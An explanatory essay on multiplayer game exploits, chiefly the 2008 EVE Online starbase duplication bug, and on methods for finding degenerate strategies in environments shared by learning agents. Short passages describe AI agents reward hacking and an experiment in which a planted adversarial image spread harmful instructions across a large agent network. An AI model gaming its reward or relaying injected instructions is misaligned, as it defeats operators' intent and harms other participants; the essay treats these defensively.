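# Lessons from multiplayer game exploits for AI environments with many learning agents

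## How exploits arise when many players share one set of rules

Multiplayer online games put many people in one world under one set of rules, and some players find exploits, which are ways to gain from the rules or code that the makers did not intend. An early case occurred in Habitat, an online world from Lucasfilm whose release GamesBeat dates to 1986. Because of a pricing mistake, a vending machine sold some items for less than a pawn shop paid for them. Players who noticed shuttled between the two, and some became millionaires overnight, according to Yan and Randell's *A Systematic Classification of Cheating in Online Games* (2005). The world's money supply quintupled in a night. The Dynamist Blog reports that when the operators asked the newly rich players where the money came from, the players said they had got it "fair and square".

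People who run environments for AI agents now have much the same problem. A learning agent is an AI system that changes its behaviour with experience, through training or what it reads while working. A simple example is DeepMind's Deep Q-Network, which learned 49 Atari games from screen pixels. When many such agents train or work side by side, they search the rules for ways to gain an advantage, much as Habitat's players did, and usually faster.

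Before opening the environment, the operator looks for strategies that would spoil it. Once people or agents are inside, the operator watches the records for strategies the first search missed and decides whether each one is an exploit or just good play. If it is an exploit, the operator tries to keep it from spreading while somebody works on a repair. The operator then changes the rules, decides what to do about the gains participants have already made, and measures what they do next, because they will respond to the repair too.

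### The operator's vocabulary

Telemetry is the record of actions, transfers and outcomes that an operator collects. *Astromech Stats* (Koster, 2004) used telemetry from the live servers of Star Wars Galaxies to report on the game's economy to its players.

A patch is a change to the rules or code of an environment already in use. Habitat's operators made one after a long argument over murder and theft. They polled the players, who split evenly on whether killing belonged in the world, and then changed the system so that people could steal and shoot only outside the city limits. *The Lessons of Lucasfilm's Habitat*, an account by the people who built Habitat, reports that some theft continued inside the city because players could still take things others had briefly set down on the ground.

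That shift is a mild case of displacement, in which players respond to a patch by moving to another exploit or a variant of the old one. Yan and Randell describe a worse case from online Go. Losing players used to disconnect to avoid defeat, so some Go services ruled that anyone who disconnected would forfeit unless they came back within a set period. Cheaters then flooded an opponent's connection so that the server recorded the opponent as the one who had left. They stayed offline themselves until the period ran out and won by forfeit under the new rule.

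A postmortem is an operator's published account of what went wrong, why, and how the operator responded. Bryan Hawley, who led the team that balances the card game Magic: The Gathering, published one, *Play Design Lessons Learned*, in November 2019 after a round of card bans. Real-money trading is the sale of game goods or currency for ordinary money. Yan and Randell mention sellers in Korea who took payment for a virtual item and never delivered it. Real-money trading matters to the study of exploits mainly because it gives a bug a cash value.

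### Four kinds of exploit

Yan and Randell list fifteen forms of cheating, many of which are ordinary security breaches, such as stolen passwords or a graphics driver modified to make walls transparent. Their category for bugs and loopholes excludes anything that requires a player to modify the game's code or data. That boundary is useful because someone using an exploit works within the environment as it stands.

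The clearest exploits are coding errors, where the program does something no designer wanted and players use it. A duplication exploit, or dupe, is a bug that creates goods or money from nothing. In the space game EVE Online, for example, a fault in player-owned starbases let factories produce valuable materials without consuming any inputs. These errors leave goods with no legitimate origin in the logs. Developers can often also reproduce the fault on a test server, which settles most arguments about what happened.

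Other exploits are strategies that are too strong, even though they break no rule and involve no faulty code. In 2019 Magic's designers released a card called Oko, Thief of Crowns, and professional players soon built their decks either around it or against it. Oko's share reached roughly 70 per cent at some championship events before the ban, according to Destructoid's *Oko has been banned from Magic*. Epicstream reported that Hawley admitted the card was much stronger than the team had intended. Oko decks were a degenerate strategy, one so rewarding that it crowds out the variety of play the makers wanted. They also dominated the metagame, the mix of strategies in use across a population at a given time. No single match record from that season would look wrong, so the evidence lies in how often people choose a strategy and how often it wins.

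Exploitability, a related measure that is easy to confuse with this, is how much a best-responding opponent could gain against a given strategy or mix of strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss, someone who always plays rock has an exploitability of 1, because an opponent can play paper every time. Someone who plays rock half the time and splits the rest evenly has an exploitability of 0.25, because paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. An even mix of all three has an exploitability of zero. A game with low exploitability can still be unhealthy. If every player uses the one best deck, nobody can gain by switching, but the game is dull. An operator who tracked only exploitability could miss a degenerate strategy.

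Another kind of exploit relies on flaws in the game's economy. Each purchase and sale in Habitat's pawn-shop loop was valid on its own. The total amount of money revealed the loop, and an operator could also have looked for the same goods going round the same circuit. Slower flaws do as much damage. In *The evolution of UO's economy*, Koster explains why inflation in the role-playing game Ultima Online was so hard to undo. The designers had set fixed sums of currency throughout the game, from the reward for killing a creature to the price of a castle. Raising the rewards to keep up with prices put more money into circulation, which devalued the currency further. Koster writes that in online games of this type, the cycle typically ended when the operator wiped all equipment and goods.

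Finally, accounts can collude. In the strategy game StarCraft, pairs of players took turns losing to each other on the competitive ladder. Each loss gave the partner a point, so both could climb to the top without playing a legitimate game. Either account alone might look like a busy player with mixed results; the evidence is in the repeated pairing, the alternating losses and the one-sided transfers of points. Collusion outside the game is harder to prove. If bridge partners tell each other their cards over the telephone, the game's message logs contain no record of it, and the operator can only judge whether the pair plays better than the visible cards allow.

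Real cases can fit more than one of these kinds. The Habitat loop began with a wrong price, which is a sort of coding error, and showed up as an economic problem. The categories are still useful because they help an operator decide which records to check.

### Why players find what testers miss

Players find bugs that testers miss largely because they play for many more hours in total. Suppose an odd sequence of actions triggers a bug, and someone stumbles on it about once in a million hours of play. Twenty testers who each play for a thousand hours have about a 2 per cent chance of seeing it between them. A hundred thousand players at ten hours a week have a 63 per cent chance in the first week. These figures are illustrative, but real testing teams do have limited time. Wizards of the Coast, which makes Magic, says that time to playtest is short in its early design meetings and that designers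 leave some of the balancing for a later stage.

Operators also have to plan for the best player in the population, so averages can mislead them. Habitat's builders spent weeks building a treasure hunt that they expected to last for days. One person worked out the critical clue in the first 15 minutes and finished in about 8 hours, before many of the others had started. The builders had planned for 20,000 inhabitants but described themselves as "in over our heads" at around 50. In their experience, the more people they involved in something, the less control they had.

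Players also have stronger reasons than testers to look for exploits. A tester who finds one reports it and moves on, whereas a player who finds one keeps the proceeds, at least for a while, and can perhaps sell them. Once one player has found an exploit, everyone else can copy it with almost no effort, so the number of people using it is weak evidence of how hard it was to find.

Testers also miss exploits because how well a strategy works depends on what everyone else is doing, and more testing time would not change that. They try a new card or weapon against the strategies they know, but after release the metagame moves to strategies that nobody on the team has seen. Biologists call the underlying effect frequency-dependent selection, in which a behaviour succeeds or fails according to how common it is. Some exploits therefore do not exist at release and appear only when enough players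 have adopted another strategy that makes them effective.

### How AI agents learn in a shared environment

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm then adjusts the agent to make actions that led to high reward more likely. The algorithm has no access to the designers' intentions. If an agent earned reward for money in Habitat, the pawn-shop loop would earn more than honest trade, and training would make the agent use it more often. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring without doing the intended task. Human players also do this. In one online Go community, the two players had to mark dead stones by hand before the system counted the score, and some cheats quietly removed their opponent's living stones to overturn the result.

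In self-play, an agent trains by reinforcement learning against copies of itself. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero surpassed every earlier version of AlphaGo this way, without learning from human games. Each improvement in the agent also improves its opponent, so the difficulty rises automatically. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) cites a simple game of hide and seek in which agents trained together learned sophisticated tool use and coordination. But learning among several agents may never settle on a stable strategy. Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of each action's value, reliably finds the best policy for a single agent under modest conditions. With several agents, it can cycle, as when a population moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Testing the agents at a single moment would show only one stage of the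 cycle.

Exploits can also spread through the text that language-model agents read. A model's parameters usually stay fixed while it works, but its behaviour depends on the text it is given, and in a shared environment other agents write some of that text. An agent that reads about a trick in another agent's notes can use it at once, without training. Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment that planted one adversarial image in a network of up to a million agents. The harmful instructions spread through routine exchanges, and the number of steps needed to reach the whole network grew only with the logarithm of its size. If the number of affected agents doubles every round, for example, twenty rounds are enough to reach a million. The researchers designed the image to spread, so the result is evidence of how fast agents can pass something on, but not of how often they would find an exploit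 unaided.

The choice of model also matters. In another study that Hammond and colleagues describe, populations of three models played a repeated cooperation game in which later generations could inherit successful strategies. Claude populations kept cooperating at around 80 to 90 per cent. GPT-4 populations started at around 70 per cent and declined, and Gemini populations were frequently below 60. Those models are old, and the percentages should not be applied to current ones. But all three populations played by the same rules, and an operator who had tested only one of them would have predicted the others badly.

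Hammond and colleagues wrote their report for the Cooperative AI Foundation. They distinguish failures in which agents with a common goal do not manage to cooperate (miscoordination), failures between agents with different goals (conflict), and unwanted cooperation in settings such as markets (collusion). They then name seven risk factors that can lead to such failures:

- Information asymmetries: private information leads to miscoordination, deception or conflict.
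- Network effects: small changes in the agents, or in who is connected to whom, greatly alter the behaviour of the whole group.
- Selection pressures: training, competition and the choices of developers and users favour undesirable behaviour.
- Destabilising dynamics: agents adapt to one another and set off feedback loops. In the flash crash of May 2010 the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that fast trading algorithms did not cause the crash but did contribute to it.
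- Commitment and trust: agents that cannot trust each other miss mutual gains, while the power to make binding commitments also makes threats credible.
- Emergent agency: a collection of harmless systems acquires goals or capabilities that none of them has alone.
- Multi-agent security: groups of agents open up new kinds of attack and new weak points.

For exploits, selection pressures and network effects probably matter most. Selection pressures determine whether agents keep using a profitable flaw after finding it, and network effects determine how far it spreads. The Cooperative AI Foundation wrote when it announced the report in February 2025 that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged. The agent incidents of 2026 have made that judgement out of date.

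### A game company and an AI laboratory in the same world

Google DeepMind is taking its agents into EVE Online, a game with a long record of exploits. *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) describes the laboratory's research partnership with Fenris Creations, the Icelandic studio formerly called CCP Games. Google also holds a minority stake in the studio, according to Ashurst, the law firm that advised on the investment. EVE Online opened in 2003. Thousands of players share its single universe, and their supply and demand drive its economy.

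The programme studies four abilities. The first is continual learning, which means picking up new skills without losing old ones. The second is memory over spans far longer than the text a current model can take in at once. The third is long-horizon planning, over weeks, months or even years. The fourth, which Moufarek and Bolton call complex multi-agent dynamics, includes cooperation, competition, negotiation and trade at scale.

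The work begins in an offline copy of EVE Online, without live players. It then moves to EVE Frontier, a related game in which players can program some of the structures, so the rules can change. Frontier is meant to be an open-ended environment, with no fixed end or single goal, where new strategies keep appearing. Habitat was open-ended in the same sense; its builders supplied activities and left the aims to the players. The partners would consider bringing the agents into live play in EVE Online and its first-person companion, EVE Vanguard, only when the agents' capabilities are mature.

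The middle stage may be the shakiest. On 30 November 2026, weeks after reducing the EVE Frontier team, Fenris announced job cuts in Reykjavík and proposed more in London (Kerr, *Eve Online developer Fenris is cutting jobs across Reykjavík and London*, 2026). The Reykjavík cuts total 25 positions, in addition to nine from Frontier, according to The Nosy Gamer's *Fenris Creations Announces A Second Round Of Layoffs In Three Weeks* (2026). Fenris says it wants to give all three of its games the chance to succeed.

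Starting offline is a sensible precaution, since an agent that finds a duplication exploit there cannot ruin anyone's savings. It also limits what the first stage can reveal, because the offline version has EVE's rules but not the live players whose trading and copying turned faults in those rules into large fortunes.

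## The EVE Online starbase exploit, from bug to ban

In December 2008 EVE Online's players learned that a few groups among them had been making valuable materials out of nothing. According to Massively's *CCP Games releases findings on EVE starbase exploit investigation* (2009), it was the largest economic manipulation by exploit revealed in the game up to that time. CCP Games, now Fenris Creations, investigated for two months and then published a long postmortem, CCP Lilith's *War makes thieves and peace hangs them* (2009). Several CCP staff contributed under their in-game names. A programmer explains the bug, an economist and an analyst estimate what it was worth, and a game master describes the punishments. Their accounts make this exploit easier than most to follow from the fault in the code to the last banned account.

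### How a reactor kept producing without inputs

A starbase is a cluster of structures that players anchor at a moon. Each silo stores one stack of one material, and reactors turn those materials into more valuable ones. Players connect the structures with one-way links, and a control tower holds the code that runs production for the whole cluster.

Production runs in hourly cycles. To reduce the load on the database, the game never stores goods in a reactor. It only records whether the reactor had enough inputs to run, then adds the finished product directly to the silo at the other end of the link. Each reactor has two markers, which record whether it produced in the current cycle and whether it produced in the previous one.

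Every cycle has two phases. In the first, the code goes through the structures in order. At each reactor, it copies the current marker into the previous-cycle marker and checks that the inputs are there. If they are, it uses them up and marks the reactor as having produced. In the second phase, the code goes through the silos and gives each one a batch from its reactor if the previous-cycle marker is set. A new reactor therefore must run for an hour before it delivers anything.

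The order matters because a reactor might otherwise try to start before the moon miner that feeds it. So the code begins with structures that have no incoming links and follows the links from there. CCP's programmers had added a shortcut here to save processing time. A silo or moon miner can start a chain because it has goods to pass on, but a reactor always needs inputs. The programmers therefore assumed that a reactor with no incoming links could never be running, and the code skipped it.

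The assumption is right for a reactor that has never had an incoming link, but not for one that was already running when a player cut its incoming links. From then on, the first phase skipped that reactor and nothing updated its markers, so the previous-cycle marker stayed set. The link from the reactor to its silo was still in place, so the silo received another batch every hour. In the table's example, the player cuts the incoming links after the second hour.

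| Hour | Incoming links | Batches of input used | Batches delivered with the bug | Batches delivered after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | connected | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | connected | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | cut | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | cut | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | cut | 0 | 1 | 0 |

By the third hour the silo has received the two batches that the player paid for. Everything it receives after that is free, apart from the cost of running the starbase. Once CCP understood the bug, the fix was simple. The code now evaluates every reactor, even if nothing links to it.

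The players who used the bug mostly chose products that depend on scarce minerals. When CCP investigated, 232 reactors were running in the bugged state. Of these, 98 made ferrogel and 52 made fermionic condensates, which are advanced materials for Tech II, the game's higher grade of ships and equipment. Another 53 made materials that go into those. All of these products normally require dysprosium, promethium or both, which were then the rarest moon minerals in the game and some of the most fought over, but a bugged reactor needed neither.

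### From a small trick to an industry

CCP's staff concluded that the bug had probably existed since starbases entered the game, which *Update regarding the Starbase exploit* (Svarthol, 2008) dates to 24 November 2004. For the first few years players used it only on a small scale. A starbase was expensive to set up and run, and the goods probably did not fetch enough to justify a large operation.

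That changed when CCP made the goods more valuable. In late 2006 it introduced invention, a feature that let more players build Tech II items, and demand for the materials rose. The corporations (organised groups of players) that knew about the bug expanded during 2007 and kept it secret. The Trinity expansion, released in December 2007, pushed demand and prices up again. By early 2008 the exploit had reached what CCP Lilith calls industrial scale, and it affected the market most in the second half of that year. The code had not changed in any way that mattered, but changes elsewhere in the game had made an exploit that was hardly worth the trouble in 2005 very profitable.

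CCP took some time to establish this history. On 14 December 2008 its economist, Eyjólfur Guðmundsson, could confirm use of the bug only from March of that year, according to *CCP Games on the extent and impact of EVE's starbase exploit* (Egan, 2008). Five days later, after restoring older databases, the company had traced its use back to January. By February 2009 CCP had evidence of use before 2007. Each date was the earliest in the records that staff had restored so far, so an operator's first estimate of an exploit's age is best read as a minimum.

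### Why CCP did not notice

Players had reported the bug at least three times before December 2008, twice in late October 2005 and once in late October 2007. CCP's staff treated each report as a fault at one player's starbase. After one of the 2005 reports, they asked the player to file a bug report, and testers closed it when they could not reproduce the problem. No procedure at the time required a bug report to include the steps that caused the fault. To reproduce this one, a tester would have had to start a reactor, let it run and only then cut its links. Staff filed the 2007 report as a possible exploit, but they dealt only with that player's problem and did not open an investigation.

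The usual remedy was to repackage the structures and hope the problem went away. Repackaging presumably cleared the reactor's markers, which would have fixed the symptom at that starbase but left the shortcut in the code. CCP Lilith acknowledges that support staff had little documentation on how starbases were supposed to behave, and that the logs lacked the detail needed to diagnose faults.

Thin logs are only part of the explanation, though. By 2008 the database held the links and production state of every running reactor, and CCP eventually used those records to find the offenders. Anyone who searched them for reactors producing with no inputs would have found the exploit, but nobody had a reason to do that until somebody understood the bug.

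The market data were harder to interpret because trade in ferrogel and fermionic condensates had grown at a similar rate since 2005 as demand kept rising, and the extra supply blended into that growth. Egan reports that Guðmundsson also told EVE's elected player council that most of the exploited goods never reached the open market. The players used them directly in manufacturing or traded them privately.

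One good clue was that the quantities traded rose in June and July 2008 while prices fell. Rising demand alone would have pushed prices up, so the combination pointed to new supply. CCP Games' *Quarterly Economic Newsletter* (2010) later drew the same inference about the mineral Megacyte, but added that it was hard to be certain. The new supply in 2008 could have come from honest producers, and to rule that out CCP would have had to compare the ferrogel players made with the minerals they used up.

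CCP's economists were also behind with their work. The newsletter for the first quarter of 2008 did not appear until October, a delay that CCP Dr.EyjoG blamed on overcommitted staff in *Quarterly Economic Newsletter, 1st Quarter 2008 is finally here* (2008). The next issue covered the first quarter of 2009, according to Engadget's *New EVE quarterly economic newsletter* (2009). The exploit was at its largest during the months without a quarterly analysis, though CCP did not connect the gap with the exploit, and a newsletter might well have missed it anyway.

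### Discovery, bans and doubts about the bans

CCP learned of the bug from a player's report, which arrived on about 2 December 2008 and sat unread in the queue for five days. On 10 December, about three days after reading it, staff removed the starbases during the game's daily downtime and announced that they had closed an exploit.

The same day, a banned player told the story on an unofficial forum under the name "anotherone". Massively's *Rumored four-year, multi-trillion ISK exploit in EVE Online* (2008) reported the post cautiously. The player claimed that the exploit had run for four years, that it had earned 2.5 to 3 trillion ISK (the game's currency), and that CCP had ignored a report about it in 2004. CCP never found a report from 2004. It eventually concluded that the bug had existed for close to four years, and the claimed earnings turned out to be too low.

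CCP's programmers wrote a database query to find everyone involved. It listed every reactor that was online, had no links pointing to it, and still had a record of producing in the last cycle. Staff reviewed the list, then used other data to work out what each reactor had made and when it had started. Some players worried that offenders might have dismantled their starbases when the news broke, but CCP had checked a backup from roughly a week before the disclosure, according to Massively.

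The 232 reactors stood at 178 starbases belonging to seven corporations. The largest operation had 81 bugged reactors and the smallest had 3. Game masters flew to each starbase and destroyed it. CCP had banned more than 70 accounts by 11 December, and the total reached 134 by February.

Two of the seven corporations, including the largest, were selling the proceeds for real money. Two more had put nearly all their gains back into expanding the operation, and the other three passed money and goods to their members' other characters. CCP removed large sums of ISK, over 30 original Tech II blueprints and many capital ships, including some titans, which are among the most powerful ships in the game. It took back what it could trace and did not rewind the whole game to an earlier date. It published no estimate of what share it had recovered.

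CCP's policy was to permanently ban anyone directly involved in a duplication exploit. CCP counted people as directly involved if they had serviced the bugged starbases or been a director of a corporation that used them. It also banned people who had moved the goods or laundered the money, and some who had benefited directly.

Under that definition, a player could be guilty without knowing about the bug. Ev0ke, one of the alliances affected, said that some of its banned members had confessed but that others had not consciously taken part, according to Engadget's *An update on the EVE Online starbase exploit*. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Eve Exploit Summary* said starbases were so complicated that some players may have been helping to run the exploit without knowing it. CCP's policy was not to discuss players' accounts with third parties, so it did not publish its evidence on individuals, and outsiders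 cannot tell how many of the 134 bans, if any, were mistaken. CCP's internal affairs department cleared the company's staff and the members of the player council.

CCP also began restructuring how staff handled exploit reports, and its testers began following up with players whose bug reports lacked the steps to reproduce a fault. It promised that its research department, which had previously studied whichever markets interested it, would monitor individual items and automate the search for anomalies. It is unclear how well these changes worked. In 2012, five players made trillions of ISK from another exploit, and Engadget reports that they used it for two weeks and reported it themselves.

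### What happened to prices

Ferrogel prices in Jita, EVE's main trading hub, had been falling since about April 2008. They rose as soon as players heard about the exploit, and by February 2009 they were back near their April level. The price of fermionic condensates rose moderately at first and then jumped to record highs. The price of the Deimos, a popular Tech II cruiser, rose from about 85 million ISK to about 95 million.

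Part of this was speculation. Traders bought up stock on the news, so prices rose before the higher cost of materials could have reached the factories. In December CCP held back its estimates for individual materials, partly to let the speculation die down.

Prices of Tech II items that did not need the affected materials support the view that the end of the exploit caused the lasting increases. The price of one such item, the Cruise Missile Launcher II, rose a little in December and soon fell back. If general enthusiasm for Tech II goods had caused the increases, its price should have stayed up too.

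The earlier fall in prices is harder to explain. It began around April, but Guðmundsson told the player council that most of the bugged reactors started up in May and June. Some of the decline may have been an ordinary correction after the price rises that followed Trinity.

### Did the size of the economy limit the harm?

CCP first estimated the gains at 6.7 trillion ISK. Its analysts multiplied the output of the reactors they had found by average prices and subtracted the cost of running the starbases. Three corporations had made 88 per cent of this profit. CCP put the final range at 6 to 12 trillion to allow for reactors that had shut down earlier and for higher past prices.

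CCP Lilith compares the 6.7 trillion ISK with the 964 trillion ISK that players traded on the market in 2008, a ratio of about 0.7 per cent. According to the postmortem, the size of the economy "saved the day" and the exploit would eventually look like a dent in the prices of a few items. In December the company had called the effects on the markets "considerable and far reaching".

The 0.7 per cent figure understates the exploit's size. It compares profit with turnover, which counts the same goods again each time somebody resells them. The figure also leaves out private trades, where many of the exploited goods went. Another option is to compare the gains with the money players held. CCP Games' *Quarterly Economic Newsletter* (2009) gives an average of about 500 million ISK per account in a snapshot of 265,000 accounts, or roughly 130 trillion ISK in total. The estimated gains equal 5 to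 9 per cent of that. This comparison is also rough, because the exploiters did not keep all their gains as cash.

The exploiters' share was far higher for ferrogel, the material they produced most. At the December meeting, a CCP analyst estimated that the exploit accounted for 35 per cent of the ferrogel market, according to Egan. This was a rough estimate from early in the investigation, and the February postmortem charts the ferrogel trades of the ten biggest exploiters without repeating or correcting it, so the figure is provisional. A large share is believable because some Tech II inputs rose in price by as much as 100 per cent in January 2009, which would be surprising if the exploit had supplied only a small part of the market.

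CCP's price indices show that the effects spread from the first stage of production to consumer goods. The first-stage index rose by about 16 per cent in January, 14.8 per cent in February and 2.5 per cent in March, a total of about 36 per cent since December, and moon materials caused almost all of the increase. In February the index for the next stage of production rose by 3.7 per cent and the consumer index by 2.7 per cent. CCP attributes the consumer increase mainly to Tech II ships and equipment, although a growing player population also added to demand.

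So CCP was right about the economy as a whole. A player who bought an ordinary mix of goods would hardly have noticed, and the game grew from about 245,000 accounts to 285,000 in the first quarter of 2009. CCP's claim is much weaker for the people who made Tech II goods or controlled the rare moons. Honest owners of dysprosium and promethium had spent months competing with goods that the exploit produced for free. The exploit had also made Tech II ships cheaper for buyers, and prices rose after the fix.

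The price of dysprosium rose 167 per cent between November 2008 and March 2009. Dysprosium and promethium both had their steepest reported falls in October 2009, when each lost 40 to 50 per cent of its price in a month. CCP Games thought this was most likely because players expected a coming update to reduce the amounts needed for Tech II production. The exploit may have been hiding a shortage caused by CCP's own recipes.

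Price indices also don't show how the exploiters used their wealth. Alliances in EVE fight long wars over territory, and three of the seven corporations belonged to alliances. Guðmundsson told the player council that the effect on those wars was unknown and probably impossible to estimate.

The size of the economy mattered as much as it did partly because the exploit ended early, when CCP found the corporations that had made most of the profit and they were still expanding. If staff had handled the December 2008 report as they had handled the earlier three, the exploit's share of the economy would probably have kept growing.

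## Finding degenerate strategies before the environment opens

An operator can look for degenerate strategies before opening by calculation or by search. Calculation works when the team can list the strategies and knows, or can simulate, how well each one does against the others. Habitat's operators, for instance, could have caught the pawn-shop loop by comparing two price lists. Search is useful when nobody can list the strategies. No tester at CCP would have thought to list "start a reactor, let it run, then cut its links", but a learning agent rewarded for materials might have done it by accident and then kept doing it.

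Calculation usually takes fewer resources than search, and its results are easier to check, but the work grows quickly with the number of strategies. Forty decks make 780 pairings of different decks, so a team that wants 1,000 games of each pairing needs 780,000 games. Calculation also can't find strategies that are missing from the list. A team with time for both can use search to add strategies to the list and calculation to work out which of them would take over.

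### A worked example of exploitability

*Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) bases its general definition of exploitability on regret. A player's regret is the most that player could gain by switching strategy while everyone else keeps theirs. If every player's regret is zero, the strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, researchers often add the two players' regrets and call the sum exploitability. If both players always play rock, each could gain 1 by switching to paper, so the sum is 2, twice the figure for rock alone. The figures here are for one strategy at a time.

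Suppose a designer adds a fourth option, X, to rock-paper-scissors. X earns 0.2 against each of the other three and 0 against itself. The table gives the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 | −0.2 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.2 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 | −0.2 |
| X | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

X never loses. If both players use it, either one would lose 0.2 by switching, so this is an equilibrium. It is the only one. If a player sometimes uses rock, paper or scissors, the opponent can earn more than zero by playing X, which leaves the player with less than zero. The player could get at least zero by switching to X, so no equilibrium includes rock, paper or scissors.

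X is still not the best reply to every strategy. It earns 0.2 against rock, while paper earns 1. In a population where 80 per cent play rock and 10 per cent each play paper and scissors, paper averages 0.7 and X only 0.2. A team that tested X against that population would rank it below paper and might decide X was harmless.

Adding a move X to rock, paper, scissors raises the exploitability of an even mix of the three original moves from zero to 0.2, a sign that agents will stop playing that mix. Always playing X has an exploitability of zero, so this measure alone would not flag X as a problem. The operator also has to check which strategies the equilibrium contains.

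### How quickly a strong strategy takes over

To estimate speed, an operator can use replicator dynamics, a model in which strategies that earn more than average become more common. Bighashdel and colleagues cite a 1978 paper by Taylor and Jonker for it. Let x be the share of the population that uses a strategy, f the average payoff of that strategy, and m the average payoff across the whole population. The share then changes at the rate

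dx/dt = x(f − m)

Suppose rock, paper and scissors stay equally common while X spreads. A player who uses X earns 0.2 against everyone who doesn't, so f = 0.2(1 − x). Each win for one player is an equal loss for another, so m = 0. The share of X therefore grows at the rate

dx/dt = 0.2x(1 − x)

This is the equation for logistic growth, which is slow at first, fastest in the middle and slow at the end. The ratio of X players to everyone else grows by a factor of e (about 2.72) every five time units. For X's share to go from 1 per cent to 50 per cent, this ratio has to rise from 1/99 to 1, which takes ln(99)/0.2, or about 23 time units. X needs another 23 to reach 99 per cent. With half the advantage, each stage would take twice as long. The result would be the same even if rock, paper and scissors were not equally common, because X earns 0.2 against each of them.

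How long a time unit lasts depends on how fast people or agents switch to whatever is working, which the operator has to estimate from earlier launches. Even without that estimate, the shape of the curve is useful because it shows that an operator who looked after ten time units, when X has only about 7 per cent of the population, could easily mistake it for a minor strategy.

Average results can mislead an operator too. X earns 0.198 per round when 1 per cent of players use it, but only 0.02 when 90 per cent do, because most of its opponents are then also playing X. Its results therefore look more balanced as it spreads. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out more generally that equal win rates are not enough to show that a game is balanced. One alternative it describes is alpha-Rank, a method that estimates which strategies persist in a population over time. It also warns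 against tuning every strategy to the same success rate, since the strategies may become so alike that choosing between them no longer matters.

Replicator dynamics models agents copying existing strategies but not inventing new ones, so a strategy that nobody uses stays at a share of zero, however strong it is.

### Restricted play

Another way to use payoffs is to ban an option for one player and measure how much that hurts them. Jaffe, Miller and colleagues proposed this method in *Evaluating Competitive Game Balance with Restricted Play* (2012). The restricted player faces an unrestricted opponent, and the designer records how often the restricted player wins. The option hardly matters if the ban makes little difference, and it may be too important if the restricted player almost never wins. In the thesis *Understanding Game Balance with Quantitative Methods*, Jaffe argues that many different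 worries about balance are questions about whether a match like this is fair.

The obvious alternative, counting how often players use each option, is a poor way to measure importance. Chess players move their kings much less often than their knights, but a player who could never move the king would be at a serious disadvantage.

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, a player who may not use rock does best by playing paper a third of the time and scissors the rest, but still loses an average of a third of a point per round to an opponent who knows about the ban. Banning paper or scissors instead leads to the same loss, so all three options matter equally. Once a fourth option, X, is available, a player banned from using any one of the original three loses nothing, because they can use X. A player banned from using X loses an average of 0.2 points per round. A designer could tell from these four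 results that X had made the other options redundant.

Jaffe and colleagues built a tool around the method and used it on a card game that teaches fractions to schoolchildren. Each player holds a red, a green and a blue monster card and can change a card's fraction with a power card. In an early version, players who never used green won about 13.5 per cent of their games against the best possible opponent. Players who never used red, or never used blue, won only 7 or 8 per cent, so green was too weak. The designers went through about twenty versions this way before they had one worth trying with people.

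The game was small enough for the tool to work out perfect play, but most games are too large for that. *Demonstrating the Feasibility of Automatic Game Balancing* (2016) objected that restricted play needs expert knowledge of the game, a program that can play it, and simulations that may take a lot of computation.

Language models have since made the need for a program less of an obstacle. In *RuleSmith* (2026), language-model agents read the rulebook of a small strategy game and play both sides with no special training. An optimiser adjusts 12 numbers in the rules, such as the cost of a unit or the damage it does. There are about 19 billion combinations, so the optimiser plays only 16 to 64 games of each candidate it tries, with more games for the promising ones. Three separate runs all reached nearly even win rates. However, the rules are balanced only for the agents that tested them,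 and a model that plays passably may never use a strategy that an expert would find in a week. The human tests so far are small. The method seems best as a first pass to remove obviously lopsided rules.

Simulation still takes many matches, because the result of any single match is noisy. Suppose a team rejects characters that win more than 60 per cent of their matches. If a character's true win rate is 58 per cent, a test of 100 matches will wrongly reject it roughly three times in ten. *Where Does Balance Break?* (Mukai, Kato and colleagues, 2026) describes BBExplorer, a program that concentrates simulations near such limits. It changes several parameters at once and first tests many combinations with few matches each. It then runs more matches on the combinations close to the limit, and changes the parameters in smaller steps as it approaches.

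BBExplorer finds parameter values at which the game is only just balanced. Developers can save these values and test them again after each patch to see whether any now make the game unbalanced. That would suit a game like League of Legends, which gets a balance patch about every two weeks. Mukai and colleagues tested BBExplorer on a simple turn-based game and a real-time strategy game, and it worked best when few parameters varied.

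### Response oracles

The methods so far need someone to supply the strategies. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) is a method that adds new ones automatically. It starts with a few strategies, estimates how each does against the others, and works out an equilibrium among them. An oracle, which is any procedure that finds a good reply to a given mix of opponents, then searches all possible strategies for the best reply to that equilibrium. PSRO adds this reply to its set of strategies and repeats the process.

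In the four-option game, PSRO might start with rock alone. The best reply is paper, and between rock and paper the equilibrium is to play paper every time. The best reply to that is scissors. The equilibrium of rock, paper and scissors is an even mix, against which X earns 0.2 and the other options earn nothing, so X joins the list in the third round. In the fourth, the oracle finds no reply that gains anything, and the process stops. X was available from the start, but it wasn't the best reply until the equilibrium was an even mix of the other three, so a tester who stopped after two rounds would have missed it.

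McMahan and colleagues introduced a version of this loop, the double oracle algorithm, in 2003. Lanctot and colleagues generalised it in 2017 and gave it its present name. They allowed approximate oracles, including agents trained by reinforcement learning, which made the method practical in games with too many strategies to list. Algorithms based on it or inspired by it have since reached the top level in StarCraft and in Barrage Stratego, a shorter version of the board game Stratego.

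Most of that work aimed to produce strong players, but the list of strategies it produced along the way is more useful to an operator, since each one was, at some stage, a way to beat everything before it. The main weakness is that the oracle cannot find the exact best reply in a large game. The regret it measures is therefore only a lower bound, and a measured regret of zero may just mean that the search was poor. Bighashdel and colleagues quote a suitably modest reading of such a result: "with these resources, we did not refute that this is an NE" (Nash equilibrium).

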